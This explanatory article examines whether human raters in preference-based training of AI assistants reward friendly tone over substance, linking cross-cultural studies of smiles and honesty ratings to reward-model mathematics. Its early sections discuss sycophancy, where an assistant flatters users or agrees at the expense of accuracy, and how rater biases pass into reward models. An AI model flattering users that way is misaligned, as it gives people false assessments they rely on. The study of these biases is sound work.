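# Smiles, warm tone and human raters: whether preference data reward friendliness regardless of substance

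## Judging by a smile and judging by tone: the background

People form an impression of a stranger's character within a fraction of a second of seeing a face, and a smile usually improves it. Krys, Vauclair and colleagues (2015), in *Be Careful Where You Smile*, found that in 37 of 44 cultures people rated smiling faces as more honest than the same faces at rest. But dishonest people can also smile at will. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT rely on a judgment that looks somewhat similar. They show people two written answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the assistant to produce more answers like the chosen ones. The people choosing might likewise judge a friendly answer to be better than it is.

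The question involves both the psychology of first impressions and the training of language models, the programs that generate an assistant's text. The two fields share little vocabulary.

### Warmth and competence

People judge one another mostly on two dimensions, warmth (how friendly and well-intentioned someone seems) and competence (how able and intelligent they seem). Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, trace these dimensions to what social animals must work out at every encounter, which is whether the other animal means them good or ill, and then whether it can act on that intention. A person can score high on one dimension and low on the other. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* gives the example that people tend to see housewives as warm but not very competent, and lawyers as competent but not very warm.

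According to *Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction*, the psychologist Bogdan Wojciszke and colleagues found that the two dimensions accounted for almost 82% of the variance in people's overall impressions of others they knew well. For faces, Sutherland and Young (2022), in *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, review studies in which judgments of good or bad intentions explain roughly 30% to 60% of the variation in impressions, and judgments of capability another 10% to 30%. Smiling is one of the cues to good intentions. Sutherland and Young also warn that impressions from faces have limited accuracy at best.

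Krys and colleagues used honesty to stand for warmth and intelligence to stand for competence. Intelligence fits competence well, but honesty fits warmth less closely, because a person can be friendly without being honest. In *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016) divide warmth into friendliness and morality, and they put "honest" under morality, along with "fair". The division held up in questionnaires from 1,808 people in Australia, China, France, Germany, Poland and the United States. Those people were describing themselves, though, and Sutherland and Young suggest that judgments from a single photograph are more superficial and blur such distinctions. An honesty rating of a stranger's photograph therefore probably depends a good deal on how friendly the stranger looks. Someone reading an AI answer has much more information, and could easily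 find the answer friendly without believing it.

An enjoyment smile accompanies pleasure, an affiliative smile signals friendly intentions, and a dominance smile asserts status or control. Krys and colleagues studied the first two. Some researchers think only context can tell those two apart, but *Shades of smiles* lists different muscle movements for each.

To compare the effect of a smile across countries, psychologists use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The women who rated faces for Krys and colleagues gave neutral faces an average honesty score of 4.48 on a seven-point scale and smiling faces 4.83. Their ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.72, so d is 0.35 / 0.72, or 0.49. The published value is 0.45 because each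 woman rated both kinds of face, and the 0.35 is divided by the standard deviation of the differences between each woman's two scores, about 0.78, instead of that of the ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.45 means that about two in three women gave the smiling faces the higher score. Krys and colleagues call this advantage the smile's honesty bonus.

### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

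Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses human judgments of text to train language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated through November 2026) describes three steps. First, developers take a language model that only continues text and train it on examples until it answers questions. Second, they collect preference data. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, sees two or more answers to the same request and picks one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, higher for answers that raters would be more likely to choose. Third, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable.

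A formula called the Bradley–Terry model usually connects the choices to the scores. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B has the score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), so A should win about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters.

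During training, the reward model receives a penalty for each recorded choice, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Reducing the total penalty makes the scores depend more on whatever features distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, which can include tone.

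The formula contains no term for whether an answer is true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, rather than correct in any absolute sense, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, and adds that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that this kind of training optimizes an assistant to give answers that the rater endorses, so the rater's biases can end up in the reward model.

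Averaging over many raters does not remove the problem either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that pooling comparisons from many people produces one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers, rather than a neutral "human preference". If raters in one country liked a friendly tone more than raters in another did, the mix of raters would affect how much friendliness raised the reward model's score.

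Developers no longer rely only on human choices for this signal. They also use AI-generated comparisons and train models on mathematics and programming tasks where a computer can check the result. Outsiders do not know how much each source contributes to the newest models. But leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, so what raters like remains worth studying.

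### What counts as warmth bias

Warmth bias is the tendency of raters to choose the warmer of two answers when the substance is equal, or even when the warmer answer is worse. Warmth here means friendly wording, praise, exclamation marks or emojis that a writer could add to an answer without changing what it says.

The definition covers both a harmless case and a harmful one. Picking the friendlier of two answers that contain the same information is a matter of taste, but picking a friendly wrong answer over a plain correct one is a mistake. A reward model can carry a preference over from the first case to the second. Suppose raters pick the warmer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The score difference that fits this win rate is the natural logarithm of 0.55 / 0.45, or 0.20. If correctness adds 0.50 to the score, a warm wrong answer scores 0.30 lower than a plain correct one and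 should win 43% of comparisons. In a subject where raters can hardly spot errors, correctness might add only 0.10. The warm wrong answer then scores 0.10 higher and should win 52%. These numbers are made up, and they assume that the effects of warmth and correctness add together, which may not be true in a real reward model. Still, a mild preference for friendliness could plausibly do the most damage where raters are least able to check the answers.

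Testing for the bias requires matched pairs, which are two answers that differ in only one feature, such as tone. Such pairs are hard to write. Lambert illustrates the effect of style with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer is to practice a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm answer calls the panic a normal reaction, but it also suggests doing one practice run right away and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. The pair could not be used to test for warmth bias, because a rater who preferred the warm answer might have liked either the sympathy or the advice.

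Someone who writes that they are panicking is asking for reassurance, more or less openly, so an answer that reassures them has done part of the job, and preferring it is not warmth bias. The same sympathetic opening in an answer about the boiling point of ethanol would be surface warmth. One of the system prompts (standing instructions to a model) in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) makes much the same distinction, instructing the model to be warm with emotional content and direct with factual content. Many real requests contain both, which makes the distinction harder to apply.

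Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, so it concerns what an answer says rather than its tone. An answer can be sycophantic in a dry tone, and a warm answer can still tell users that they are wrong. Praise can be either warmth or sycophancy. "Great question!" is surface warmth, but calling a hopeless business plan brilliant is sycophancy because it gives the user a false assessment.

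Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied tone and agreement separately, although they call both "sycophancy". They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in manner, and that either came to agree with the participant or kept presenting both sides. Participants rated the neutral chatbot as more authentic when it came to agree with them (4.09 on a seven-point scale) than when it stayed balanced (3.71). They rated the complimentary chatbot as less authentic when it came to agree (3.55) than when it stayed balanced (4.03). A study that did not separate tone from agreement would have missed this difference. One weakness of the experiment is that participants hardly noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness and the neutral one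 4.81.

Length and formatting also need to be measured separately from warmth. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Among answers to the same request, those that were one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, and a similar increase in lists and headings was associated with 1.93 more points. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual. Chen and colleagues rightly measured positive sentiment and phrases of praise or validation separately. A sentence of sympathy makes an answer longer, so a comparison that ignores length can mistake a preference for long answers for a preference for warm ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise treats structure and sycophancy as separate biases in its tests of reward models.

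### The chain from face to model

Research on smiles can tell us about AI assistants only if four claims hold. People must reward a friendly cue more than it deserves as evidence. The size of that reward must vary with the setting in which they judge. Raters must treat friendly text much as they treat friendly faces. And training must pass the raters' preference on to the assistant.

Krys and colleagues found direct evidence that people judge smiling faces to be more honest, and that this honesty bonus was smaller in countries with more corruption. Whether the bonus is larger than smiles justify also depends on how well smiling predicts honesty, which ratings alone cannot show.

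The step from faces to text is a hypothesis. One reason to take it seriously is that both cues are easy to produce. People can smile without meaning well, and a language model can produce kind words as easily as curt ones. Sun and Wang add that people who communicate only by text rely more on style, since they have no face or voice to go by. But unlike someone rating a photograph, who has nothing else to go on, someone rating an answer can, at least in principle, check it. This difference is serious but may not be decisive, because Sutherland and Young cite evidence that impressions from faces affect behavior even when people have better information available.

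Only studies of text can settle the matter, and their results so far are mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), for example, found that chosen answers were slightly more positive in tone, but that sentiment and politeness had limited influence on their own. The effect of a rater's country also needs its own test, with people in many places judging the same answers, because a link between corruption and trust in a smile does not establish a link between corruption and trust in a warm written tone.

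Researchers can study how preference data shape an assistant without referring to faces, by checking what reward models score highly and how an assistant changes when developers train it on those scores. How warmth then affects the assistant is a separate question. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports one such effect in its title, but researchers made those models warm deliberately, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary raters would have made them warm.

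## How smiling faces were rated in 44 cultures

Much of the evidence on how smiling affects ratings in different cultures comes from one experiment. Between 2011 and 2015, Krys and colleagues gave the same short booklet of photographs to 5,216 students on six continents. They analyzed responses from the 4,519 who had answered every question about honesty and intelligence. Most of the 44 "cultures" are countries, but India has two samples (from the states of Kerala and Karnataka), as does South Africa (white and non-white students). Hong Kong and Taiwan are counted separately from China. A typical sample had about 100 raters, though Iran had 42 and Kuwait had 298.

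### What the raters saw and did

Each booklet showed eight people, four smiling and four with a neutral expression, with equal numbers of men and women. Raters scored every face on eight words, from 1 (doesn't fit at all) to 7 (fits perfectly). The honesty scale used "honest", "authentic", "false" and "unnatural", and the intelligence scale used "intelligent", "smart", "dumb" and "stupid". The negative words were scored in reverse.

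The booklet came in two versions, and half of the raters got each one. Anyone who smiled in one version had a neutral face in the other. No rater saw the same person twice, but the two groups together rated all eight people with both expressions. If one of the eight had an honest-looking face, that person raised the smiling average in one group and the neutral average in the other, so the advantage canceled out and the remaining difference comes from the expression.

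A smile can also look smug, which would have distorted the comparison. In a preliminary test, 183 Polish students rated the smiling faces as more joyful than the neutral ones (d = 1.40) and more affiliative (d = 0.68), but no more dominant (d = 0.02). The test was run only in Poland, so students elsewhere may have read the smiles differently.

### The honesty bonus

Raters judged smiling faces significantly more honest in 37 cultures, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The average d across all 44 samples was 0.40. In the other seven samples (Argentina, Indonesia, Iran, the Maldives, Zimbabwe and the two from India), d was between −0.08 and 0.09. None of these values differed significantly from zero, so raters did not find smiling people significantly less honest in any culture.

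Press reports often got this wrong. The Asian Age's *Why people from some countries don’t smile* listed Argentina, Zimbabwe, Iran and Russia as places where people thought smilers less honest. The Russian students rated smiling faces as significantly more honest (d = 0.21), and the other three samples showed almost no difference. The Atlantic's *Why Some Cultures Frown on Smiling* described a smile in some countries as evidence that you are "a tricky fool", but no sample rated smiling faces significantly lower on both honesty and intelligence. Only Karnataka had both values below zero, and only barely (−0.08 for honesty and −0.03 for intelligence). Krys and colleagues were partly responsible for the confusion, because they worded their prediction as smilers seeming more dishonest as corruption rises, when they found that the honesty advantage of smiling shrinks.

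The table lists 14 of the 44 samples, ordered by honesty bonus. The corruption ranks are from 2010, with 1 as the least corrupt. The last column gives the reliability of the honesty scale.

| Sample | Raters | Corruption rank | Honesty (d) | Intelligence (d) | Reliability of honesty scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 99 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Australia | 112 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
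| Philippines | 114 | 134 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| South Korea | 112 | 39 | 0.52 | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| United States | 79 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Japan | 103 | 17 | 0.47 | −0.41 | 0.83 |
| Germany | 78 | 15 | 0.43 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| Nigeria | 112 | 134 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| France | 102 | 25 | 0.23 | −0.16 | 0.86 |
| Russia | 113 | 154 | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.79 |
| Iran | 42 | 146 | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
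| Zimbabwe | 120 | 134 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Indonesia | 120 | 110 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| India (Karnataka) | 92 | 87 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

With about 100 raters, each of these d values has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. Switzerland and Zimbabwe clearly differ, but the gap between France (0.23 for honesty) and Germany (0.43) may be due to chance.

### Intelligence is a separate judgment

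Smiling had a much less consistent effect on rated intelligence. It raised the ratings in 18 cultures, lowered them in six and made no significant difference in 20. The six lowest effect sizes were in Japan, Kerala, Iran, South Korea, Russia and France. The French result is marginal, since a d of −0.16 from 102 raters falls short of the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

Japanese students rated smiling people as more honest than neutral ones (0.47) but less intelligent (−0.41), the clearest case of a smile affecting the two judgments differently. South Korean students did much the same. Among German students, smiling raised honesty ratings by a typical amount and intelligence ratings by a full standard deviation. Across the 44 samples, the honesty and intelligence effects have a correlation of about 0.46, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. So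 cultures that rate smiling people higher on one trait tend to rate them higher on the other, with many exceptions.

The relative importance of the smile and the culture also differed between honesty and intelligence. Krys and colleagues report partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. For honesty, the smile itself explained 10.9%, and cultural differences in its effect explained 4.2%. For intelligence, the figures were 1.0% and 5.4%. A smile therefore makes people seem more honest in general, though how much depends on the culture, while whether it makes them seem more intelligent depends mostly on where the rater lives.

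### Corruption and the size of the honesty bonus

Krys and colleagues predicted that corruption would weaken the honesty bonus, reasoning that people who often meet dishonesty have reason to doubt a friendly face. Their main measure was the ranking in Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2010* (2010), which combined 13 surveys and assessments in which business leaders and country experts judged how corrupt a country's public sector was. It ranked 178 countries, with Denmark, New Zealand and Singapore tied for first place as the least corrupt and Somalia last.

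The honesty bonus was smaller in countries with worse corruption (its correlation with corruption rank was −0.53). Three other corruption measures also correlated with the bonus, with absolute values of 0.51 to 0.59, all in the direction Krys and colleagues had predicted. None of the four measures correlated significantly with the intelligence effect.

A correlation of 0.53 means that corruption rank accounts for about 28% of the variation in the bonus between cultures. With only 44 samples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7 in size. The honesty bonus differed widely among three countries despite their sharing rank 134. It was 0.02 in Zimbabwe, 0.35 in Nigeria and 0.70 in the Philippines. Australian students rewarded a smile as much as Filipino students did, although Australia ranked eighth. A straight line fitted to all 44 samples predicts a bonus of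 about 0.22 for the Philippines, which lies farther from the line than any other sample.

Krys and colleagues also fitted a model to the individual ratings, which gives the size of the effect in points on the seven-point scale. For a photograph of a woman it comes to

predicted honesty bonus = 0.3233 − 0.0017 × corruption rank

For a photograph of a woman, the model predicts a smiling bonus of 0.32 points at rank 1 and 0.07 at rank 150. It adds 0.178 for a photograph of a man, so his bonus is 0.50 at rank 1 and 0.25 at rank 150. These predictions fit the overall averages well. At rank 63, the average for the 44 samples, the model predicts gains of 0.22 for women's faces and 0.39 for men's, and the observed gains were 0.22 and 0.38. The model predicts a small advantage for smiling people even in the most corrupt countries, because the bonus for a woman's face would reach zero only at about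 rank 190, beyond the end of the index.

Corrupt countries also tend to be poor, so the bonus might depend on wealth instead. Krys and colleagues tested this by adding income per person, life expectancy and the share of people living in rural areas to the analysis. The standardized coefficient for corruption barely changed, from −0.53 to −0.48, but its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship) rose from below .001 to .04. The estimate became less certain because corruption and poverty overlap so much that 44 samples can hardly separate them. The three added measures had coefficients close to zero, which favors corruption as the better predictor, but a p-value of .04 is weak evidence that corruption drives the difference.

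The ranking is also a crude measure, because small differences in rank among the more corrupt countries mean little. On Transparency International's ten-point scale, the first 22 places span scores from 9.3 to 7.1, while the 50 places from 105 to 154 span only 2.9 to 2.1. Zimbabwe scored 2.4, with a margin of error from 1.8 to 3.0, so its true rank could have been anywhere between about 101 and 170.

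### Uncertainty avoidance and the intelligence effect

The best predictor of how a smile affected rated intelligence was uncertainty avoidance, meaning how far a society relies on rules and orderliness to make the future predictable. GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness), a study of 62 societies, scored each one on this from 1 to 7. The scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the effect on rated intelligence. Their correlation with how much a smile raised rated honesty was 0.24, which was not significant.

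The term "uncertainty avoidance" can mislead, because the psychologist Geert Hofstede had earlier used it for a different measure. Krys, Hansen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Do Only Fools Smile at Strangers?* that Hofstede's measure reflects how much people long for certainty, while the GLOBE score reflects whether their society already has structures that provide it. The two measures correlate at −0.61. The Asian Age described uncertainty avoidance as anxiety about uncertain situations, which is closer to Hofstede's idea and would make the finding hard to understand, because the low intelligence ratings for smiling people came from societies with fewer firm rules.

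Krys and colleagues suggest that a smile expresses confidence. Where the future is uncertain, confidence looks out of place, and onlookers may take it for stupidity. However, the raters did not score the faces for confidence or for being out of place, so the experiment supports the correlation but does not test this explanation.

The model for individual ratings gives

predicted intelligence effect = 0.2096 × uncertainty avoidance − 0.7745

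which is zero at a score of about 3.7. Above that score smiling people should seem more intelligent, and below it less. The United States scored 4.15, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.10 points, close to the 0.08 that the 2014 paper reports. It does worse at the extremes. Germany scored 5.19, which predicts a gain of 0.31 points, and the German students showed a gain of 0.68. Iran scored 3.67, just under the turning point, so the formula predicts almost no effect, but Iranian students rated smiling faces 0.32 points lower. The value of 3.7 is the middle of a broad trend, and a country's score gives only a rough idea of how its people will react.

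The relationship held after controlling for income per person and inequality, with a coefficient of 0.65 for uncertainty avoidance. It is also unlikely to be a chance result of testing many correlations. Krys and colleagues compared the two smile effects with 39 country characteristics, and about four of the 78 correlations would look significant by chance. But they had named uncertainty avoidance and corruption as predictors and given their reasons, and both results are far stronger than the usual significance threshold requires.

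### Differences between men and women

Smiling raised honesty ratings somewhat more among female raters (d = 0.45) than among male raters (d = 0.31). Its effect on intelligence ratings was small among both women (d = 0.15) and men (d = 0.08).

Raters judged photographed women more honest than men when both had neutral expressions (4.55 against 4.36), but almost equally honest when both smiled (4.77 against 4.74). Men gained more from smiling, perhaps because people expect women to smile. Neither gender pattern's effect on the honesty bonus varied significantly between cultures, so the different proportions of women in the samples (from 37% in Israel to 91% in Italy) probably do not explain the differences between countries.

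### Limits of the experiment

The raters were students with an average age of 22. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that such samples may not represent whole cultures. Students in Lagos and Zurich may have more in common with each other than the general populations of Nigeria and Switzerland do. If so, the experiment understates the differences between cultures. The rule about missing answers also removed more people in some places than in others, including 32 of the 93 participants in Egypt.

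All the photographs came from one American database. Of the eight people shown, four were European American, two African American and two Indian. Students in China or Japan therefore saw no East Asian faces, and raters in many countries were judging people who looked foreign to them. Raters who distrusted these smiles might well have trusted smiles from people in their own country. The small number of photographs is also a weakness. Sutherland and Young cite findings that impressions can differ as much between photographs of one person as between different people. With only one smiling picture of each person, an unusually charming or awkward smile could have affected the results in every country.

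Raters also read at the start of the booklet that, according to research, people can judge others quite accurately from their looks. This claim overstates the evidence and may have encouraged raters to give a smile more weight than they would in ordinary life.

The raters also lost nothing by misjudging a face, since they were not lending money to the people in the photographs or hiring them. Nor did they know why the person was smiling. A d of 0.40 on a questionnaire therefore does not measure how much more people would trust a smiling stranger with something valuable.

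The link with corruption comes from comparing countries. The experiment did not record how much corruption each student had encountered, so it can't show whether people with more experience of dishonesty trust smiles less than their compatriots do. Krys and colleagues urge caution about inferring cause and effect, and several other differences between countries could produce the same pattern.

### A problem with the honesty scale

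The four words in the honesty scale, "honest", "authentic", "false" and "unnatural", may not have measured the same impression in every culture. If they did, a rater who scored a face high on "honest" should also have scored it high on "authentic" and low on the other two. Cronbach's alpha measures this consistency. It is close to 1 when the answers agree well, and researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum for a usable scale. Alpha was 0.90 in Switzerland and the United States but only 0.55 in Zimbabwe and the Maldives, and 0.50 in Karnataka.

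The honesty scale was least consistent where the honesty bonus was smallest. Across the 44 samples, the scale's alpha correlated with the bonus at 0.63, more strongly than corruption did. The problem was smaller for the intelligence scale, whose alpha correlated with the intelligence effect at only about 0.21.

Low reliability alone could not have produced bonuses near zero. Random error spreads the ratings out without moving their averages, so it makes d smaller but cannot remove a real difference. Suppose the true bonus is the same everywhere and appears as a d of 0.50 where alpha is 0.90. Where alpha is 0.50, the same bonus should appear as

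0.50 × √(0.50 / 0.90) = 0.37

The published values use the spread of each rater's differences instead of the spread of the ratings, and noise has a larger effect on differences between scores than on the scores themselves. Allowing for that lowers the figure to about 0.32. The actual values were −0.08 for Karnataka and 0.02 for Zimbabwe.

So the averages themselves must have been closer together in these samples. The students may have seen no extra honesty in a smile, or they may have understood the words differently. A rater could reasonably call a smile put on for a camera "unnatural", and would then mark smiling faces down on that word while marking them up on "honest". That would make the scale inconsistent and the bonus small, whatever the rater thought about honesty. Careless answers would have the same two effects, since someone who ticks boxes at random gives smiling and neutral faces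 the same average score.

The scale also tended to be less consistent in more corrupt countries (a correlation of −0.54 between rank and alpha), which matters for the corruption finding. Holding alpha constant shrinks the correlation between corruption rank and the honesty bonus from −0.53 to −0.29, with a p-value of about .06. Leaving out the six samples with the lowest alphas gives −0.40. Holding alpha constant may remove part of the real effect. If people in corrupt countries do draw less on smiles when judging honesty, their answers to the four words might agree less for that reason. Still, the relationship between corruption and the bonus is probably weaker than the published figure, and estimating how much weaker would require a better scale.

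The scale alone does not explain the results in some samples. Indonesia, Georgia and Albania all had an alpha of 0.69, but their honesty bonuses were 0.00, 0.54 and 0.44.

### Earlier and related studies

The idea about uncertainty avoidance came from a smaller experiment with the same design. In 2014, Krys and colleagues reported intelligence ratings from 559 students in China, Germany, Iran, Norway, Poland, South Africa and the United States. Students rated smiling people as more intelligent in Germany and China and less intelligent in Iran, with no significant difference elsewhere. The correlation with uncertainty avoidance was 0.88, but it was based on only eight samples, counting the two South African groups separately.

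The larger experiment is not a fully independent test of that result. Its Iranian sample matches the earlier one in number of raters (42), average age (21.21) and alpha for intelligence (0.79), so these are almost certainly the same people. The other samples from the seven countries also look very similar in the two papers. The correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.63 with many new cultures added, which suggests that the small study overstated the relationship, though 0.63 is still substantial.

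The team had also considered other explanations. Hansen and Kryś, in *Tylko głupcy uśmiechają się do obcych?* ("Do only fools smile at strangers?"), looked at six of the seven countries and pointed to collectivism and assertiveness. Neither correlated significantly with the intelligence effect in the 44 cultures. *It is better to smile to women*, another seven-country experiment, replaced Iran with Mexico and tested whether women see smiling people as more honest than men do. The difference between female and male raters in the 44-culture study fits that hypothesis.

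Older research agrees only partly with the results for individual countries. According to Krys and colleagues (2014), earlier studies had found that smiling people seemed more intelligent in Hong Kong and the United States, but not in Brazil or Japan. In the 44-culture experiment, a smile made no difference to rated intelligence in Hong Kong (0.01) and no significant difference in the United States (0.15), while it raised the ratings in Brazil (0.31) and lowered them in Japan. Some of the older studies used photographs of only one man and one woman, which may explain the disagreement. The disagreement is a reason to rely more on the overall pattern than on any single country's figure.

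In an experiment with 151 participants, *Smiling across borders* asked members of a host culture to judge an immigrant who was either smiling or not. Participants rated the smiling immigrant as both warmer and more competent, but the effect on competence was significant for the Pakistani immigrant and not for the Moroccan one. Smiling again affected ratings of competence less consistently than ratings of warmth.

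*The Effect of the Intensity of Happy Expression on Social Perception* compared weak and strong smiles on Chinese faces. Stronger smiles made people seem more sociable but no more trustworthy. Chinese students in the 44-culture experiment did rate smiling faces as clearly more honest (0.53), so a smile may make someone look more honest in China, but a bigger smile may not add to the effect. The finding on smile intensity also suggests that raters can find a person friendlier without finding them more honest, which the four-word scale could not test.

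## Whether a smile is good evidence of honesty

The students who rated faces for Krys and colleagues saw smiling people as more honest. They were right only if honest people smile more often than dishonest ones, and a smile is very easy to fake.

### How far a smile should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks that a stranger has a 50% chance of being honest. Suppose also that honest people smile at first meetings 80% of the time and dishonest people 40% of the time. Out of 100 such strangers, 50 are honest and 40 of those smile, while 50 are dishonest and 20 of those smile. So 40 of the 60 smiling strangers are honest, and a smile should raise the belief from 50% to 67%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer for any starting point:

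P(honest, given a smile) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × d)

Suppose 50 of 100 strangers are honest, and 40 of those 50 smile. If dishonest people learn to smile 72% of the time, 36 of the other 50 will smile too. Then only 40 of the 76 smiling strangers are honest, so a smile raises the belief that a stranger is honest only from 50% to 53%.

The honesty bonus compares a smiling face with a neutral one, so the table shows the belief after each. It also shows both beliefs for someone who starts out more distrustful.

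| Starting belief | Dishonest people who smile | Belief after a smile | Belief after a neutral face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 67% | 25% | 42 points |
| 50% | 72% | 53% | 42% | 11 points |
| 30% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% | 34 points |
| 30% | 72% | 32% | 23% | 9 points |

Lowering the starting belief from 50% to 30% only reduces the difference from 42 points to 34, because a distrustful person still learns a lot from a smile that dishonest people seldom imitate. If dishonest people imitate it more often, the difference falls to 11 points even when the starting belief stays at 50%. To get the same reduction from distrust alone, the starting belief would have to be about 7%.

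The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, h/d, which is 2 in the first case and 1.11 in the second. If the ratio were 1, a smile would carry no information about honesty, and if dishonest people smiled more often than honest ones, a smile should lower trust.

### What this predicts for corrupt societies

Corruption could shrink the honesty bonus in two ways. People in a country with more dishonest people start out trusting strangers less, which by itself should make only a modest difference. The bonus would shrink more only if dishonest people in corrupt countries smiled almost as often as honest ones and others had noticed. A corruption index gives some indication of how common dishonesty is, but not of how often dishonest people smile. Krys and colleagues did not measure this in any country, although their explanation depends on it.

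The results of Krys and colleagues suggest that general distrust in corrupt countries explains little of the pattern for women's photographs, though it may play a part for men's. If people in those countries distrusted everyone, they should have rated neutral faces as less honest too. In the model the researchers fitted to the individual ratings, the predicted rating of a woman's neutral face falls by only 0.06 points between corruption rank 1 and rank 150, too little to distinguish from zero, while her bonus for smiling falls by 0.25 points. For a man's neutral face the predicted fall is larger, at 0.22 points. Students in different countries may also use a seven-point scale differently, so this comparison is less secure than one between two faces that the same student rated.

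The theory also has to explain why dishonest people don't smile all the time. If smiling wins trust and has no downside, every dishonest person should do it, and the likelihood ratio should drift toward 1 everywhere. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, describe a cat-and-mouse game in which opportunists copy any easily visible mark of a cooperative person. Only marks that are subtle or hard to copy then remain informative. One candidate is the Duchenne smile, which most people find hard to produce at will. It tightens the muscles around the eyes as well as lifting the corners of the mouth. But Krys and colleagues cite evidence that people in only some cultures use the eye muscles to recognize a "true" smile.

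### Trusting a smile with money

Researchers often measure trust with a trust game. One player can keep a sum of money or hand it to a partner. If the player hands it over, the experimenter increases the amount, and the partner decides whether to share the gain or keep everything. The first player profits from handing over the money only if the partner is trustworthy.

*The value of a smile* (Scharlemann, Eckel and colleagues, 2001) used a version of this game with photographs of 60 people, each shown both smiling and with a neutral expression. Players trusted the smiling partners 68.3% of the time and the neutral ones 55%, according to *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities* (Centorrino, Djemai and colleagues, 2011). Those percentages correspond to 41 and 33 out of 60. If players made only 60 decisions about each kind of photograph, the 13-point gap has a margin of error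 of about 17 points, so this result is weak on its own. *Facial Regulation During Dyadic Interaction* cites several later experiments that also linked smiles to trust or cooperation, but all of them measured a single decision rather than a continuing relationship.

Krumhuber, Manstead and colleagues (2007), in *Facial Dynamics as Indicators of Trustworthiness and Cooperative Behavior*, tested whether it matters how genuine a smile looks. Earlier research had found that posed smiles appear and vanish faster than spontaneous ones, so the researchers animated the mouths of three women and varied only the timing. The "authentic" smile took 0.8 seconds to form and 2.1 seconds to fade. The "fake" one formed and faded in about 0.4 seconds each and stayed at full strength for about four seconds in between.

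In the first experiment, 48 female students saw three women, one with an authentic smile, one with a fake smile and one with a neutral face, and chose a partner. Just over 60% chose the authentic smile, a third the fake smile, and 6% the neutral face. In the second experiment, 90 students played for real money with assigned partners. Each student could keep £1 or pass the decision to the partner, who could then take £1.25 and leave the student 80p, or pass the decision back so that both could have £1.20. A student who passed the decision on risked 20p to gain 20p. Among students whose partner had an authentic smile, 93% took the risk, compared with 63% for the fake smile and 30% for the neutral face.

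The timing mattered a great deal, but the fake smile still doubled the share of students who trusted their partner, which gives people a strong incentive to fake. The experiment cannot show whether the students were right to prefer slow smiles, because the "partner" was a computer program that always cooperated. The authentic smile was also an animation, so a person with the right tools can evidently copy its timing.

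### Whether convincing smiles pay off for the person who trusts them

Testing whether a smile is good evidence of honesty requires real partners who can keep the money. Centorrino and colleagues ran such an experiment to test the theory that a convincing smile is a costly signal. Such a signal stays informative because people who lack the quality it indicates find it harder or less worthwhile to produce. In their model, people who enjoy repaying trust get more out of receiving the money, so they put more effort into smiling convincingly. People playing for larger sums also put in more effort. If both predictions hold, people who respond to convincing smiles will do better than people who ignore them.

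The researchers recruited 84 people in Toulouse as partners and had each record two video clips of about 15 seconds, giving a name, age and occupation in a standard sentence. The instructions only asked the partners to persuade a viewer to send money and did not mention smiling. In Lyon, 198 students watched the clips, decided whether to send a stake and then rated each clip, including how genuine the smile was on an eight-point scale. The experimenters tripled any money sent, and the partner could return nothing, the original stake, or one and a half times that amount.

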